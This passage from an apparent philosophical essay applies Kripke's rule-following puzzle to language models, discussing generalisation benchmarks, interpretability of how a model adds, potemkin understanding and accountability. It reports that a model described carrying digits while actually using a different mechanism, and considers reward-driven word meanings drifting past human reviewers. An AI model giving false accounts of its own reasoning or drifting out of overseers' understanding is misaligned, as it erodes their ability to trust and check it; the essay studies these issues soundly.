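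These tests would be easier to trust if they had succeeded on a word whose history researchers already knew. Researchers could start with a model that uses "water" normally and train it in a simulated laboratory that also contains a clear solvent. At first, every task would have the same correct answer for both liquids, and they would reward only that answer. They would save checkpoints throughout, repeat the training from several random starting points, and train other copies that also had to keep predicting ordinary human text.

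Some later tasks would require the model to tell the two liquids apart. The researchers would tell the model which liquid was in the flask and see whether it stopped calling the solvent "water" in its working. People who hadn't seen the earlier checkpoints would use the transcripts to work out what the model meant by "water", and would predict the effect of each paraphrase before anyone tried it.

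If the word's meaning never drifted, even in copies rewarded only for answers, meanings inherited from human text would be more stable than Sullivan and Koller's proof guarantees. If it drifted only in those copies, developers could keep some human text in the later stages of training as a precaution. The worst result for developers would be if the meaning drifted but the people deciphering the word still read it as ordinary English. Manual review like the review that caught "watchers" would then not be enough, and developers would have to test important words at each checkpoint, including those that still looked normal.

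## Whether past use shows which rule a model follows

A small neural network can add five-digit numbers correctly in many tests and still get 77778 + 22222 wrong. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions such a network, studied earlier by Quirke and Barez. The final digits, 8 and 2, add up to 10, and the carried 1 has to pass through four more columns that each add up to 9. Only about one in 22,000 random sums has a carry like this, so a developer who tried a thousand sums would probably not encounter one.

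The network's rule agreed with addition on nearly every sum anyone would try, much as Kripke's quus does. Similarly, even if a model has used "prime" correctly in every case its developers have tested, they still need a reason to expect that it will use the word as people would in new cases.

Teachers also need a reason to think a child has learned to add, and a page of correct sums usually gives them one, because they know how children go wrong. A child may forget to carry, but teachers don't meet children who add perfectly up to 57 and then answer 5. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function that determines whether the concept applies to each possible example. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she has the right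 interpretation. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every middle line wrong, so a single poem exposes her mistake.

A test of understanding written for people is valid for a model if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do, but nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand them.

### An evaluation built on Kripke's puzzle

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a model's training to the finite list of sums in Kripke's example. They argue that past use can't determine how a word applies to new cases, and that a benchmark only makes the list longer. They therefore tested whether ten open-weight models could form a general rule and apply it.

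In one task, a model reads that a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It has to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply that formula to a problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. On 214 pairs of problems like these, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the second problems directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When they had to use the formulas they had written, the larger model scored 86.9 per cent and the smaller one 72 per cent, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not have shown.

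With numbers of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score for using its formula fell to 43.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote more than 85 per cent of the formulas correctly. But Qwen3-32B scored only 36.4 per cent on the same problems without a formula, so long arithmetic probably caused much of the trouble.

Another task supplied the rule. The prompt explained how to add two numbers a column at a time, and the model had to record every step before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 out of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Its record of the steps had little to do with its answers. Across 1,000 problems, it recorded the right carry 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had written the same carry at every step. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its own last step.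 For 55900 + 40560, it recorded nothing but zeros as the digits of the sum and then gave the correct answer, 96460. (The paper's main text says that 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came from a correct use of the rule, but its appendix seems to say that none did.)

Barman and colleagues conclude that these models haven't mastered abstraction (forming a general function from particular cases) or recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output). They think a system needs both, as well as experience of how people use words, to extend a concept reliably to new cases. Their evidence covers a limited range of systems, since none of the ten was a leading commercial model and they switched off Qwen's option to reason at length before answering for the formula and addition tasks.

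### Whether this tests the sceptic's puzzle

Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that a speaker is following one rule rather than another. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because the right answers are known independently. They therefore take for granted what the sceptic questions, and measure how far a model's answers agree with addition. This is a question about ordinary generalisation, and further tests can rule out rival rules one by one. The scores aren't evidence for or against the sceptic, and Barman and colleagues recognise that even a perfect score wouldn't answer him.

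The results bear on a problem Kripke raised for the dispositional reply, which is how to tell a mistake in following one rule from success in following another. Barman and colleagues expect a model's performance to decline gradually as the inputs grow if it has learned a rule, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it hasn't.

If a model has the same small chance of slipping in every column, a 35-digit sum gives it seven times as many chances to go wrong as a five-digit sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right, so occasional slips alone would reduce its score to 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, at 35 digits. It scored 39 per cent, which isn't far from that. Llama-3.1-70B should have fallen from 82 to about 25 per cent, but it got no 35-digit sums right.

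The collapse is much clearer in models that the team trained on sums up to a fixed length.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

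Lucie's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 13.6 per cent when the numbers grew by a digit or two. Random slips can't explain that drop. Lucie had apparently learned something that matched addition only up to about the length of its training examples.

The last row shows that the training examples weren't the only influence on which rule a model learned. The markers showed each digit's column, but not how to add or carry. With them, Qwen extended what it had learned to many longer sums. Developers who know how a network represents its inputs may therefore have some idea of which rule it will learn, even when several rules fit its training data equally well.

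### How a model adds 36 and 59

Developers can also look for the rule inside the network. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on its Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on how models work internally. One part traced how the model completes "36+59=". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to a recognisable property, and for how each feature influenced the next.

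Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the features behind its answer of 95 in that conversation were the same as before. The researchers explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do addition by a separate process.

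If "carried the 1" has its ordinary meaning, the model's account is false. A more charitable reading, in which the phrase stands for whatever makes the sum come out in the nineties instead of the eighties, fits badly because in the model's account the carrying comes after the last digits are added. The path for rough sizes runs alongside the path for last digits and doesn't depend on its result. The charitable reading would also make the phrase true of almost any method that gets the right answer.

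### What the mechanism predicts

Developers who know the mechanism have reason to expect correct answers in cases they haven't tried. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. Since volume 1 appeared in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. *A Geometric Calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns the result into February. Success on plain sums is therefore some evidence that a model will also add correctly when it works with dates and tables.

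Knowing the mechanism can also show where to look for mistakes. If Claude's rough estimate were off by more than about 5, its answer should have the right last digit but the wrong tens digit, as in 85.

A model writes the first digit of a sum before the others, so it has to anticipate whether the later columns will carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead, which is another weak point. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry. They do, and the sum is 402, but in 143 + 255 they don't, and the sum is 398. A model that looks only at the tens can't distinguish these cases. With two numbers this problem is fairly rare, since the tens add up to 9 in about one sum in ten, but the method fails when there are several numbers to add.

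The Anthropic researchers plotted how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots are good evidence about two-digit addition but weaker evidence about longer numbers. The table of last digits would still be correct for longer numbers, but the rough path would have to estimate every sum to within about 5, and it isn't clear that it would be that accurate for a sum in the millions.

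The sceptic could accept everything in the study, because a quus-like description of each feature fits the same 10,000 sums. But the mechanism helps developers with the narrower question of whether a network will stop adding normally on sums they haven't tried. A network that added numbers below 57 normally but otherwise answered 5 would need some part that responded to numbers of 57 or more. Developers can look for such a part without trying every sum. This won't find every exception, since a network may also fail because it lacks, for example, a way to pass a carry through four columns.

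### Defining a concept and using it

A developer who wants to know what a model means by a word may ask it for a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues tested how much a correct definition shows. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and when asked whether its words rhymed, it answered that they didn't. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

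"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The tests then measured how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The paper gives this result as 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

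*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human results for comparison, and points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a fair objection, since many people who can define "prime" would guess that 91 is prime. The post also says that the scaling makes the error rates look larger, and halves all of them, although the paper says that it scaled only the classification results in that table. Finally, the post questions the psychology examples, which came from 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Experts labelled these, but a model could reasonably disagree with some of the labels.

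Another of the study's tests compared a model's answers with each other rather than with anyone's labels. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation the researchers asked it which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2 per cent. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39 per cent of the tasks that asked for an example. It may have had a stable but mistaken concept, or struggled with the tasks' extra conditions. Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding in terms of a single interpretation that covers all of a model's answers. No single interpretation covers conflicting answers like GPT-4o's, so in such cases there may be no fact about which rule the model is following.

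The study's newest models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best current ones, so its rates may no longer be typical. The egg problems allow a rough comparison with Qwen3-32B, a somewhat later model. It wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly to numbers of ordinary size, but only 90 to 13-digit numbers. The gap between stating a rule and using it therefore depended heavily on the size of the numbers.

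People who can define a word can usually apply it, so a person's definition is good evidence that they can do both. Developers have to establish that connection separately for each model, and perhaps for each kind of word. This matters most for words such as "uncertain", because a model can learn an excellent definition from a dictionary regardless of what causes it to write "I was uncertain about that answer".

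### Whether training is a practice of correction

Some philosophers think that neither a model's answers nor its mechanism could show that it follows a rule. On their view, following a rule is a social status, like being married, that depends on a person's relationship to others. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) gives the basic idea that a rule has force only where people learn it, apply it and correct one another.

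Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this view to language models. He follows the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people who assert something take on a commitment that others can challenge, and lose the right to make the claim if they can't defend it. Fenoglio argues that a model can produce the results of addition without following its rule, because only people judge the model's answers and only people are accountable for them. He thinks no test of the model's behaviour could show otherwise, because being accountable is a status and not a kind of behaviour. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems that status.

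Training is somewhat like correction. If a model answers 115 to 68 plus 57, reinforcement learning makes that answer less likely, much as a teacher's marking does for a child. Users also correct models, and a model can redo the sum or defend its answer. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) think the norms of language arise because people need to coordinate. They see no barrier in principle to a machine joining in by adjusting its use of symbols in response to feedback. They mention young vervet monkeys, which at first make alarm calls in the wrong situations and learn the right ones by watching adults. They believe language models already work with meaning.

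Unlike a pupil, a model doesn't carry a user's correction into other conversations unless the developers store it or use it in training, because the correction doesn't change the model's weights. This difference probably doesn't prevent a model from following a rule, since a person who can't form new memories can still follow the rules of chess. It is harder to make a model accountable. If its arithmetic ruins a set of accounts, the user or the company has to answer for it, and training changes the model without holding it responsible for what it wrote.

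How much accountability matters depends on which version of the social view is right. Kripke's version requires only enough agreement with other people's answers, which a model can reach. Brandom's version also requires a speaker to take part in giving and assessing reasons. Children learn to do this gradually, and it is hard to say at what age they begin to follow the rule for addition. A supporter of Brandom could say that adults treat children as future participants, but people could treat models that way too.

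Developers can call 115 a mistake on either version, because human practice determines the right answer whether or not the model has any status. Giving a model the status wouldn't make its next answer more reliable, just as a qualification doesn't stop an electrician from wiring a house badly. But continued correction has a practical advantage over a benchmark, which Barman and colleagues describe as a frozen record of judgements. Users keep bringing new cases, including some that no tester thought of.

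### Looking for hidden exceptions

Researchers could test how much inspecting a network's activations helps predict its behavior by planting exceptions. They would train many small networks to add, and teach some to give wrong answers on a narrow class of sums, such as those with a carry through four columns. A separate team would look for the exceptions without knowing which networks had them. Half the team could only give the networks sums to solve, and the other half could also examine their activations. Before any further testing, each half would state the range of numbers over which it expected each network to add correctly.

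If the group with access to the activations found many more exceptions than the other group, developers would have a good reason to rely on evidence about a model's mechanisms in cases they haven't tested. If both groups missed most of the exceptions, a model's success on past cases would give developers little reason to trust it on new ones. The researchers should repeat the experiment with larger models and with a word such as "prime", since a method that works for a small adding network may not work for a conversational system.

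Researchers could test definitions in a similar way. They could give people and current models the tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues used, to see whether the gap between defining and using a concept is unusual. They could also alter the features that a model uses when it defines "haiku" and see whether it then sorts poems differently. If it did, the definition and the sorting would depend on some of the same internal states, and a developer could give the definition more weight.

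These experiments wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic or settle whether models follow rules in Fenoglio's sense. Whether a model follows rules in that sense depends on what people do after it makes a mistake, including whether they let it contest the correction and whether anyone other than its makers and users is ever held responsible for the result.
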